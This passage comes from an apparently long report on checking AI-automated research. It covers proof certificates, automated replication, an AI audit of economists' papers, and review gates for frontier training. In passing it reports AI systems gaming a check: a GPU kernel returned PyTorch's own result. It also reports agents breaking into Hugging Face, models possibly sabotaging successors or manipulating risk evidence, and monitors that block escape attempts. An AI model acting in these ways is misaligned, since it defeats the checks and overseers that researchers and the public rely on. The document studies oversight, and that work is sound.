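If x is false, constraint 1 requires y to be true, which breaks constraint 2, so x must be true. Constraint 3 then requires y to be true, which breaks constraint 4, so no solution exists. The certificate lists which constraints to use at each step, so the checker only has to follow the list. A real certificate may have millions of steps, but the checker can still be simple.

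Philipp had AI agents build such checkers and prove them correct. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. The system blocked agents from changing a specification after its review. For most certificate types, separate agents wrote two checkers, which accepted 15,662 certificates from one kind of solver. The work also exposed bugs in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, some of which reported that a problem had no solution when one existed.

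This approach could have helped the agent swarms that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran. The swarms' own checking program accepted invalid steps until another agent noticed. A proof that the checker was correct would have ruled out this kind of mistake.

A proof of correctness covers only what its specification states. Philipp found that swapping two commands at the end of an early version of one checker would make it print "verified" for every certificate it rejected, yet the program would still pass verification. He extended the proof to cover this step. Deliberate attacks on the whole system did not break the verified checkers, but they exposed six faults in the surrounding tools that enforced the rules, which he then repaired.

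Ordinary software can be proved correct too. In *Lean* (2026), de Moura describes how a general-purpose AI model converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input. Agents could do the same for parts of a research loop, such as the code that prepares data or calculates a score.

Whether a certificate can settle a claim depends mostly on whether the claim is about mathematics or about what happens in an experiment:

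| Claim | Can a certificate settle it? | What people or experiments must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm always returns a correct answer | Yes | Whether the specification describes the real task |
| No schedule is faster than this one | Yes | Whether the assumed running times are realistic |
| A rewritten program gives the same results | Often | Whether small rounding differences matter, and how fast it runs |
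| A new training method produces a better model | No | Whether the gain is real and repeatable |
| The gain carries over to larger models or new data | No | How the method performs there |
| A model is safe to release | Only for narrow, precisely defined properties | What "safe" means and how people will use the model |

By this standard, a certificate could cover many of the optimization results from Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarms. It could have shown whether each of Sakana's GPU kernels computed the right answer, which would have exposed the one that returned PyTorch's result. It would not have corrected the speedups inflated by slow baselines. It could not have established any of the 20 improvements from Karpathy's loop, because each was a claim about how well a model predicts text after training.

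Mathematics can still support an experimental claim. Bertran and colleagues proved that, with enough test items and few enough attempts, a measured accuracy is probably close to the true one. A kernel could check the proof. But the theorem assumes that the test items are a fair sample of the cases that matter, and no kernel can check whether future users will ask similar questions.

Better tools may let certificates cover somewhat more. Lean's website lists the May 2026 release of TorchLean, which connects Lean to PyTorch and should make it easier to prove facts about particular neural networks. That would help most with exactly defined properties, such as a limit on how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. Nobody has defined honesty or good judgment exactly enough to use in a proof.

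Much of the research that matters most to leading AI companies is about how trained models behave, so formal certificates will probably replace only a small part of the human review of that research. Fukui sees the same limit in medicine and psychology, where a result depends on data and measurement as well as argument. In those fields, the nearest equivalent to a proof checker is a computer that reruns the analysis on open data.

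## Can automated replication replace a human check?

AI agents can rerun published code that is known to work, often for less than the cost of an expert's time. They are much less reliable at rebuilding an experiment from its description, which is a better test of whether the result is right. A rerun can replace a human check that a paper's numbers are real. A person still has to judge whether the experiment was a fair test of the claim, because repeating a badly designed experiment repeats its flaws.

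### Rerunning, varying and rebuilding

In a *reproduction*, researchers rerun the original code on the original data to see whether they get the reported numbers. In a *robustness test*, they change one reasonable choice at a time, such as the random seed or which data to leave out, and see whether the result still holds. In a *replication*, they test the claim again with new code, new data or both.

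| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it tends to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Made-up or miscopied numbers, missing files | Bugs, bad data, poor design |
| Robustness test | Results that depend on one lucky choice | Bugs in the shared code, bad data |
| Replication with new code | Bugs, undocumented steps | Bad data, poor design |
| Replication with new data | Results peculiar to one dataset | Poor design, and bugs if the code is the same |

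Rerunning the earlier training program, which omits the warm-up phase, would give the reported score, so the reproduction would succeed. An agent that writes its own program from the paper's description would include the warm-up and probably get a different score, which would prompt someone to look for the cause. But writing a new program takes longer, and the new program may be the one with the mistake.

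Studies in economics and political science show how much a rerun can miss. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) examined 110 papers from leading journals and found that more than 85% of the results were fully reproducible, but about a quarter of the studies had coding errors. According to Brodeur (2026), 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same direction in robustness checks. Science Friday reported that SCORE, a large US government-funded project covering economics, education and psychology, replicated only half of the results it tested. The projects covered different papers, so stricter tests may not explain all of the difference in their success rates.

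### How much is one success worth?

The value of a successful replication depends on how much more often true claims pass than false ones:

new odds = old odds × (chance of success if true / chance of success if false).

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, true claims replicate 90% of the time, and false ones replicate 20% of the time. The starting odds are 1 to 1. One successful replication multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises the probability to 82%. A second independent success raises the odds to about 20 to 1, or 95%. If the first replication fails instead, the odds fall to 1 to 8, or 11%.

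| Outcome | Claim that starts at 50% | Claim that starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 82% | 33% |
| Two independent successes | 95% | 69% |
| Two successes that share the same flaw | 82% | 33% |
| One failure | 11% | 1% |

The right-hand column may be closer to an automated loop, where most proposed changes don't help. In that column, a claim still has about a 30% chance of being false even after two independent successes.

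If both attempts use the same faulty dataset, the second will succeed whenever the first does, so it adds no evidence. Attempts can also be partly independent. If a false claim that has passed once has a 60% chance of passing again, a second success raises the probability that the claim is true only from 82% to 87%. Two agents built on the same model may be only partly independent, much as AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.

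An exact rerun usually provides weak evidence about whether a claim is true. If 95% of true claims and 85% of false ones pass an exact rerun, a success raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to just 53%. Rerunning is still worth doing because a success is strong evidence that nobody made up the numbers.

When a weak agent fails to replicate a claim, that is also little evidence against it. Suppose an agent replicates 40% of true claims and 5% of false ones, and a claim has a 50% chance of being true before the agent tries it. A success raises that probability to 89%, but a failure lowers it only to 39%, because the agent also fails to replicate most true claims. A company could therefore count such an agent's successes in a claim's favor and send its failures to a stronger agent or a person.

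### What can agents reproduce?

Agents have improved fastest at rerunning code. CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether agents can run a paper's released code and recover its results. PaperBench, from early 2025, tests whether they can rebuild 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (Huang, 2026) puts early scores on such benchmarks at 19% to 21%. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that models had effectively solved CORE-Bench by September 2026. But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code was already known to work, so a high score doesn't show that agents can handle other papers.

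PaperBench's early score is also out of date. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports 57% reproduction success in tests that drew on PaperBench. The agents could use the original authors' code, however, so the increase isn't all due to better models.

Salunkhe and colleagues built a harder test from 100 papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025. For each paper, they chose one number that the agent had to match within a set tolerance. The difficulty depended on what the authors had released:

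| Released by the authors | Agent's task | Papers the best agent reproduced | Share of papers at the conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% | 33% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% | 44% |
| Data only | Write the code as well | 15% | 13% |

The other 10% of conference papers reported no experiments or depended on materials that agents couldn't get. Weighting the three success rates by how common each kind of paper is gives an overall rate of about 30%. For comparison, one long-running human effort reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code. That effort covered different papers and had no fixed computing budget.

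The results probably understate what the best agents can do, because the four models tested did not include Claude, GPT or Gemini. The agents also gave up early, using an average of 29% of their computing budget in failed attempts. In 63 of 400 runs, the main error was that the agent wrote the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Better instructions might fix some of these problems without a better model.

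*PRBench* tested six agents in March 2026 on reproducing 30 physics papers, with the agents writing all the code themselves. The best, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the methods and 92% for following instructions, but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. No agent reproduced a single paper end to end, which required a score above 90% on every measure. A person who checked only that an agent had understood the paper and delivered every file would have greatly overestimated how well it had reproduced the results. These models are several generations old, so their failure is weak evidence about current ones.

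Despite its name, *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can write papers rather than whether they can repeat results. Six systems received the hypotheses, experimental designs and main findings of eight prize-winning papers and wrote their own manuscripts. AI reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 manuscripts. People then reviewed those ten and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. Most of the systems used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them more suspicious. The AI reviewers did not rerun the experiments, so their approval was no substitute for replication.

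### Finding errors by running the calculation

Huang's own experiment suggests that replication can find errors that reading misses. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reproduce 111 published papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for calculating the properties of materials. Each agent had two to four hours. The agents' results were within 5% of the published value for 76% of 571 numerical claims. These agents did much better than those in *PRBench*, but they used established software instead of writing their own and could leave out claims they considered infeasible.

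The agents raised substantive concerns about 47 of the papers (42%) without being asked to criticize them. Of the 88 concerns, 85 came up only after an agent had run a calculation. One paper reported a gap of 571 units between two energy levels in a material, but the agent got 429. The agent was probably right, because its method matched the paper's figure for a similar material to within 2%, and laboratory experiments had measured the disputed gap at 400 to 410.

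The concerns are not confirmed errors, and one person classified them all. When agents on two separate computers examined the same 12 papers, their kinds of concern about the science overlapped for only five. The papers had also been peer reviewed, which presumably removed many errors that a careful reader could spot. A reader might therefore find a larger share of the errors in unreviewed drafts from a research loop.

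Huang also had an agent examine in depth a paper on very small transistors. The agent listed 14 concerns, only two of which directly matched any of the 21 that the paper's reviewers raised. The paper assumed that electrical contacts have no resistance. The agent calculated that with realistic resistance, the claim about the smallest transistor would fail. The reviewers had not mentioned this problem.

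The agent made a mistake of its own, which a human reviewer found by reading its report. The agent had fitted a straight line to three calculated frequencies where the physics requires a curve, and reported a value from the fit as a finding. Rerunning the calculation would have led to the same frequencies and the same wrong interpretation. Huang notes that a separate AI reviewer might have caught the mistake too, but nobody tested this.

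Replication is less useful when a paper has nothing to run. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in The Economist on an experiment with economic theory papers. AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw, but people were still needed to locate the flaw reliably. In computational physics, by contrast, getting a different result when rerunning a calculation can show where to look.

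### Putting people last

Liu and colleagues propose a review process in which people read a result only after machines have checked it. Instead of an ordinary paper, authors would submit an *agent-native research artifact*, a structured folder that agents can use directly. The folder contains the claims and the reasoning behind them, the code with its full settings, a record of what the authors tried, and the raw results.

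Software first checks, in minutes, that every claim links to an experiment and every experiment to its code. An AI auditor then assesses whether the evidence fits each claim. For example, if the claim is that one part of a method caused an improvement, the auditor looks for an experiment that isolates that part.

Over the next hours or days, another agent reruns the experiments behind the most important claims on a small scale, with less data or shorter training. It checks whether the effect goes in the claimed direction, not whether it reproduces the exact number. The agent can't see the reported results, so it can't copy them. If testing a claim would exceed the computing budget, the agent marks the claim "unverified" and estimates the cost of the test. People then receive both reports and judge whether the work is new and important.

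This order saves human time on papers that fail a mechanical check, but the small-scale rerun can pass a useless method or reject a good one, because some improvements disappear at full scale and others appear only there. Liu and colleagues also leave interpretation partly to the AI auditor, and Huang's straight-line error shows how a correct calculation can lead to a wrong conclusion. A person who read only for novelty and importance might miss such an error.

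The record of failed attempts could help reviewers account for selection effects. An ordinary paper may mention only the best method, but a reviewer who knows from the record that it was the best of 50 can discount its score or demand a test on fresh data.

Liu and colleagues tested the artifacts but not the whole review process. Reproduction success rose from 57.4% to 64.4% when agents worked from an artifact instead of the paper and its code. That gain is useful, but agents still failed more than a third of the time, and people would need to check many of those failures to find out whether the paper or the agent caused them.

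### Who checks an automated audit?

In October 2026, an anonymous website published an AI audit of 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, many with coauthors. Saez and Zucman are best known for their work on inequality and wealth taxes. The audit, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, lists 2,035 problems and classifies 147 as serious enough to change a headline number. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra examined each paper separately and recomputed its main numbers from the original data where possible. A third agent then tried to refute every problem and discarded those it refuted.

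The economist Tyler Cowen publicized the audit on October 28. In a blog post with the same title, Cowen (2026) called for "a radical revaluation of this work". Zucman replied the next day that other researchers had scrutinized the work for years and that its code and data were public. He called the promotion of the audit a hit job.

Kelkar (2026), a Berkeley colleague of both economists, points out in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that the audit's own data and code were not public. Kelkar quotes the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who is hopeful about AI replication in general but argued that replications must themselves be replicable and that the lack of public data and code was reason enough to ignore the audit. By Kelkar's account, Zucman's replies defended the research as a whole and did not answer individual findings. Kelkar reported no resolution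 as of November 16 and thought the dispute had achieved nothing.

Readers can check some of the audit's findings without its code, so they would be wrong to ignore all of it. One paper estimates that a minimum tax on very rich people in Britain would raise £10 billion. According to the audit, the paper assumes that everyone worth more than £100 million already pays 0.2% of their wealth in income tax, while the study it cites uses 1.2% for those worth up to £1 billion. Anyone can check this by comparing the paper with the study. Using the cited figure would reduce the estimated revenue to about £8 billion.

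Other findings depend on judgment. One objection in the audit is that another paper counts all corporate tax as paid by shareholders, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. With the agencies' method, the measured fall in the top 1%'s tax rate since 1950 would be 8 to 10 percentage points instead of 13. Economists disagree about who bears this tax, so the difference does not show that the paper is mistaken.

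The audit also reports that 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction made the papers' claims look stronger. This could reflect bias by the economists, but it could also result from the grading. The third agent graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's main claim, so a mistake that made the claim look too weak would get a low grade and drop out of this count. *Replication reflections* warns of a similar problem when people reanalyze a study, because they can try many alternatives until one gives a negative result. It recommends that they justify their alternatives in advance.

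The Saez–Zucman audit also had no comparison group. The Economist's report, as quoted by Cowen, describes an AI-assisted check of 100 randomly chosen papers from the top five economics journals. The AI models raised 4,158 issues, nearly three times as many per paper as the Saez–Zucman audit. A person also checked for serious errors, and only about one paper in ten had a grave one, whereas the audit reported a serious problem in 69% of Saez and Zucman's papers. The gap could mean that Saez and Zucman's work is worse than average, or that the two projects defined serious errors differently. Running the same audit on similar papers by other economists would help settle this.

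Independent economists could also test the audit by checking a random sample of its 147 serious findings. If they checked 50 and found them all correct, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the findings were wrong. This would take far less work than repeating the audit, though they would need the audit's calculations to check the less obvious findings.

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) describe a more open approach on a much larger scale in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*. They published under their own names, explained their methods and promised to release the workflow. The workflow reran the code for 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%).

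That figure is compatible with the high reproduction rates that Brodeur and colleagues found, because an article contains many numbers. If each number had a 95% chance of coming out right, independently of the others, an article with 30 numbers would have a 79% chance of at least one discrepancy. Many discrepancies may be trivial, but checking them would take one person nearly two years at an hour per flagged article. Automated replication can therefore create a lot of human work as well as replace it.

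The workflow also tested robustness in 1,908 articles. In 963 of them, removing a single unit of data changed at least one estimate by more than 100%. But an estimate close to zero can easily double without affecting the article's conclusion, so someone has to decide which estimates matter.

### What is too costly or too vague to repeat?

Salunkhe and colleagues excluded experiments that needed more than 96 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. At their price of $2 an hour, the most expensive experiment they allowed costs $192, about the same as the human review in the earlier examples. A training run of 10^25 calculations would take about 7 million processor-hours at an average of 40% of top speed, so repeating it would cost about $14 million. A fair test of a training method needs several runs because results vary by chance.

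Companies can still replicate some claims about such a model without training it again. Testing a finished model is much cheaper than training it, so another team can check how well it answers medical questions, for example. But the team can't establish why the model does well this way. If the developers credit a new training method, the only direct test is to train a similar model without it. The team can do this with small models, but then it has to assume that the effect is the same in large ones.

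New data may also be hard to get. *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* argues that agents will soon be able to do most of the checking that relies on existing information, such as looking for bugs and varying the analysis. Testing whether a result holds on new data is harder to automate. Getting new data is less of an obstacle in AI research than in economics, because an agent can often generate it by running another experiment. It is more of an obstacle for claims about people, such as whether programmers finish their work sooner with a new coding assistant.

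Many claims are also too vague to replicate. Liu and colleagues checked PaperBench's 8,921 requirements for reproducing its papers against the papers' text and found that the text fully specified only 45%. Missing settings, such as how fast a model should learn, accounted for about a quarter of the gaps. An agent has to guess missing details, so a failed replication may mean only that it guessed wrong. *LLM-Assisted Replication as Scientific Infrastructure*, which describes attempts to reproduce classic papers from several fields, also attributes failures to incompletely described methods. It concludes that automated replication can locate discrepancies but can't settle whether a claim is true.

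Complete code does not help if the claim is unclear. One paper in Salunkhe and colleagues' benchmark claims that its method improves how models that handle both images and text adapt to new tasks. Salunkhe and colleagues made this testable by picking a single result, 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of satellite images. An AI model proposed such targets, and people checked the selected papers. An agent that matches the number has confirmed one result on one dataset. Whether that is enough to support the broader claim depends on how well the target was chosen, and an agent that can choose its own target may pick an easy one.

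## How should review differ between small experiments and frontier training or deployment?

A small experiment rarely justifies human review, but the decision to train a frontier model (one meant to be among the most capable in the world) justifies it even if the AI systems that planned the training almost never make mistakes. The two differ in how much harm an error can do, which depends on how easily someone can undo the decision, how long the error stays hidden and how much other work it affects in the meantime.

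### A ladder of decisions

The main decisions at an AI company form a rough ladder:

| Decision | Direct cost | Reversible? | When an error shows | What the error affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | Cents to a few hundred dollars | Yes | In minutes if it crashes, perhaps never if it doesn't | Later experiments that build on it |
| Merged code change | Minutes to days of work | Usually | Hours to months | Everyone who uses the code |
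| Large run | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | The result, but not the cost | Days to weeks | Plans for the next frontier model |
| Frontier training run | $10 million to more than $100 million | The result, but not the cost | Weeks to months | Every product that uses the model |
| Release | Little, once the model exists | Only if nobody else has a copy | Hours to years | Users and the public |
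| Using a new model to build its successor | Almost nothing to begin | Only by redoing the work | Possibly not until a later model | All later models |

At $2 per processor-hour, a five-minute experiment on one processor costs roughly 17 cents, and a week on 1,000 processors costs roughly $340,000. A training run ten times as large as the $14 million one discussed earlier would cost about $140 million.

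The direct cost of a decision is a poor guide to its stakes. Starting to use a new model for research costs almost nothing and can happen long before release. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's researchers were already using an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, to write software and automate engineering. If such a model introduced a subtle flaw into its successor's training, a review just before the first model's release would come too late to prevent it.

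The delay before anyone notices an error can matter more than the direct cost. The loss from a wrong result is roughly

L = direct cost + (later results per day × days until discovery × cost of redoing each).

Suppose a wrong result cost 17 cents to produce, and 20 later experiments a day build on it, each costing $5 to redo. If someone finds the error after a day, the loss is about $100, so the $200 review from the earlier examples costs more than it could save. If nobody finds it for 90 days, the loss is about $9,000, and the same review saves more than it costs whenever more than 3.7% of results are wrong. An automated check that finds errors within a day can therefore make human review unnecessary, even if it doesn't prevent any errors.

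Some errors stay hidden for a long time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic later downgraded its February verdict. A missing filter produces no error message, and the conversations look normal to anyone who isn't checking for it.

### How reliable would a frontier run have to be?

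Suppose a review of the plan for a frontier run costs $50,000 and catches 60% of errors, and a failed run costs $100 million. By the break-even formula, the review pays until the error rate falls below

50,000 / (0.6 × 100,000,000) = 0.083%,

or about 1 run in 1,200. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low would take about 3,600 comparable runs without an error. A company that started a frontier run every month would need 300 years, and its models and methods would change many times before then. If it had only its reviewers' records to go on, it would need 6,000 reviews that found nothing, because the reviewers miss some errors.

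A year of monthly runs without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 22%. Smaller runs can provide more evidence, but some problems appear only at full scale. The company may have good reasons to think its error rate is far below 22%, but it can't establish a rate as low as 0.083% by counting successes.

The review is also cheap enough to be worthwhile even if it misses most errors. If 1% of plans contain an error that would ruin the run, the review saves $600,000 on average, 12 times its cost. It would break even if it caught only 5% of these errors.

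A company can limit its losses by pausing to check the model early in the run. If it checks after spending 5% of the budget, an error that is visible by then costs about $5 million instead of $100 million. A $50,000 review before the run is then worth its cost only if such errors affect more than 1.7% of runs. About 180 runs without such an error would be enough to rule out a rate that high, but at one run a month that would take 15 years. Early checks also miss errors that become visible only after training, such as a tendency to deceive users in rare situations.

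### Is it enough to guard the top?

If people check only the plan for a frontier run, as these figures might suggest, they may miss errors that the plan inherits from agents' unsupervised work on smaller experiments. Suppose the plan combines 200 changes that agents tested and accepted in small experiments, and each has a 1% chance of containing a silent error. The plan will contain two errors on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 87%. To be 95% sure that it contains none, the company would need an error rate below 1 in 3,900 for each change.

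At $150 an hour, $50,000 pays for about 330 hours of review, or 100 minutes for each of the 200 changes. That may be enough to check the code and logs of the changes, but not to check how the loop chose them. Karpathy's loop ran 700 experiments to find 20 improvements. At that rate, the 200 changes would come from 7,000 experiments, and a reviewer would have less than three minutes for each experiment.

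Many of these errors do little harm, because a change that makes no real difference wastes some effort but doesn't ruin the model. The company can also test all the changes together at an intermediate scale, as Karpathy did with the 20. If half of them were useless, the combined gain would be smaller than expected, so the company could detect the problem without anyone reading 200 logs.

A combined test can't find errors that leave the score unchanged or raise it, such as test questions leaking into the training data. A test may also be too small to detect a gradual loss, as probably happened with instruction-following in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment. Combining several of their winning methods might do much more damage than using any one alone.

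Small experiments can also harm people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself.

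Reviewing the results of every small experiment would be a poor way to prevent such incidents. Suppose one experiment in a million causes $100 million of damage. A company that runs a million experiments a year has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. But the expected damage is only $100 per experiment, so a $200 review of each one would cost more than it saved. A review of the results would also come after the damage. Limiting what the agents can reach is cheaper and takes effect before any damage occurs. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

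### Audit samples and escalation rules

A company can audit a random sample of small results instead of reviewing them all. Suppose a loop produces 10,000 results a month. Reviewing every result at $200 each would cost $2 million, while auditing 100 would cost $20,000. If 5% of the results contain errors and auditors catch 60% of the errors in their sample, the audit has a 95% chance of finding at least one. For a problem that affects only one result in 1,000, the chance is about 6% at the same detection rate. A small sample can therefore reveal that a loop has become unreliable, but it will probably miss rare errors.

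The sample should include ideas that the loop rejected, in case a bug makes it discard good ones.

An *escalation rule* sends an output to a person when it meets a condition the company set in advance. The condition might be an unusually large gain, a change to the scoring code, a request for new permissions or a disagreement between two checkers. The most useful condition is probably that a more expensive step is about to depend on the result. If 200 of the 10,000 results are candidates for the next large run, reviewing those 200 costs $40,000. Review of the other 9,800 can wait until someone wants to use them.

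This rule deals with much of the accumulation problem, because each change gets a closer check before it enters an expensive plan. The Claude Code team similarly uses estimated risk to decide how many people must approve a code change.

Escalation rules need audit samples too, because reviewing only flagged results can't reveal the errors the rules miss. Suppose the 10,000 results contain 100 errors, and the rules flag 500 results, including 80 of the errors, which leaves 20 errors among the other 9,500. Even if auditors never miss an error, a random sample of 300 unflagged results has only a 47% chance of including one. A sample with no errors shows only that the error rate among unflagged results is below about 1%, so as many as 95 errors could remain, more than the 80 the rules caught.

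A rule also needs to specify what happens if nobody responds. Fortune reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and automatically pause the activity if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. An agent may be able to do a lot in half an hour. Anthropic's tool blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and then alerts a person. Stopping the task first is safer if the tool recognizes the behavior, but each false alarm ends a legitimate experiment.

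### What have AI companies put in place?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. If people at a company only approve results, whether the company meets this condition depends on whether approving results counts as research. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed (two years' worth of progress in one year), plausibly in large part because of automation.

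For models beyond this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behavior and training that conflicts with the company's published principles. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The plan relies mainly on monitoring and does not require a person to approve each result. If the AI that reads the logs shares blind spots with the AI that did the work, both will miss some problems.

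In the policy, Anthropic separately recommends measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to all of them alone. These include reviewing code and restricting access to give AI models fewer opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind risk assessments, and might manipulate the evidence. A person who approves a frontier run based on an AI-written summary would face the same problem.

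Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, which include reviews of code changes and isolated environments for training and testing. Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally, as well as before release. The report includes a review by Claude of the main risk assessment.

#### Waiting periods

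In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The delay could grow if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

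The third restriction applies to building successors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei suggests that a law should initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it.

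A waiting period isn't itself a review gate, because it can end without anyone's approval. It gives people time to find problems, so its value depends on how quickly problems come to light. Suppose each flaw has a constant chance of coming to light each day. The share that people would find before the wait ends is then:

| Time to find half of the flaws | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
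|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 75% | More than 99% | More than 99% |
| 30 days | 28% | 75% | 88% |
| 11 months | 3% | 12% | 17% |

A two-week wait is enough to catch flaws that ordinary testing soon reveals, but not flaws that take as long to surface as the missing filters did. More intensive testing during the wait could help as much as extending it.

Waiting periods also slow AI progress, which gives people more time to prepare for stronger models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout a period of rapid automation, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone it by about two months. But the six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two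 or three days, largely because other research continues.

These estimates are very uncertain, and they compare a repeated wait with a single delay. They still suggest that a short wait before a company uses a new model for research can slow progress more than a longer delay to one training run. But the six-week delay was not mainly meant to slow progress, and the extra security may still justify it.

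#### Embedded evaluators

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication.

This is a large change from METR's earlier work with the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed only the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A reviewer who sees only the company's account will have trouble finding a problem that the company left out or didn't know about, so better access should raise the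 detection rate.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use, so the work covers several steps of the ladder. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week project to assess how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception and reward hacking.

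Evaluators look for errors and judge whether a company's tests measure the right things, but the company still decides whether to go ahead. Evaluators' influence comes mainly from being able to publish, which may be too slow to stop a training run that begins next week.

#### Government power to stop a model

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would make some of these voluntary measures compulsory. Developers would have to assess risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and accept outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

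A power to block is weaker than a requirement for approval, because the company can go ahead unless an official objects in time. An overworked agency may therefore let a dangerous model through, whereas under an approval requirement it would delay safe models. Requiring approval only before release would leave training and internal use unchecked unless the law covered them separately.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports giving the government power to block or deter deployments with a significant risk of catastrophe, but warns against overly broad or heavy-handed regulation.

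### Are these gates too weak or too costly?

Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks they should be longer. He favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but argues that risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgments about which ones to block. He would prefer to limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research, which would not depend on anyone correctly judging a particular model's risk.

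Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful procedures and moderate caution will be enough, and calls even the standard Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate". If he is right that nobody yet knows how to make far more capable AI safe, a company's plan could still fail even if a reviewer found every mistake in it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the company's evaluator program falls far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the program doesn't meet the promise, but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

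Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a voluntary gate has any effect. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would probably expose such a deception. Evaluators with enough access to the company's plans could check directly.

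The opposing view is that a gate's drawbacks are too great if only one company has it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

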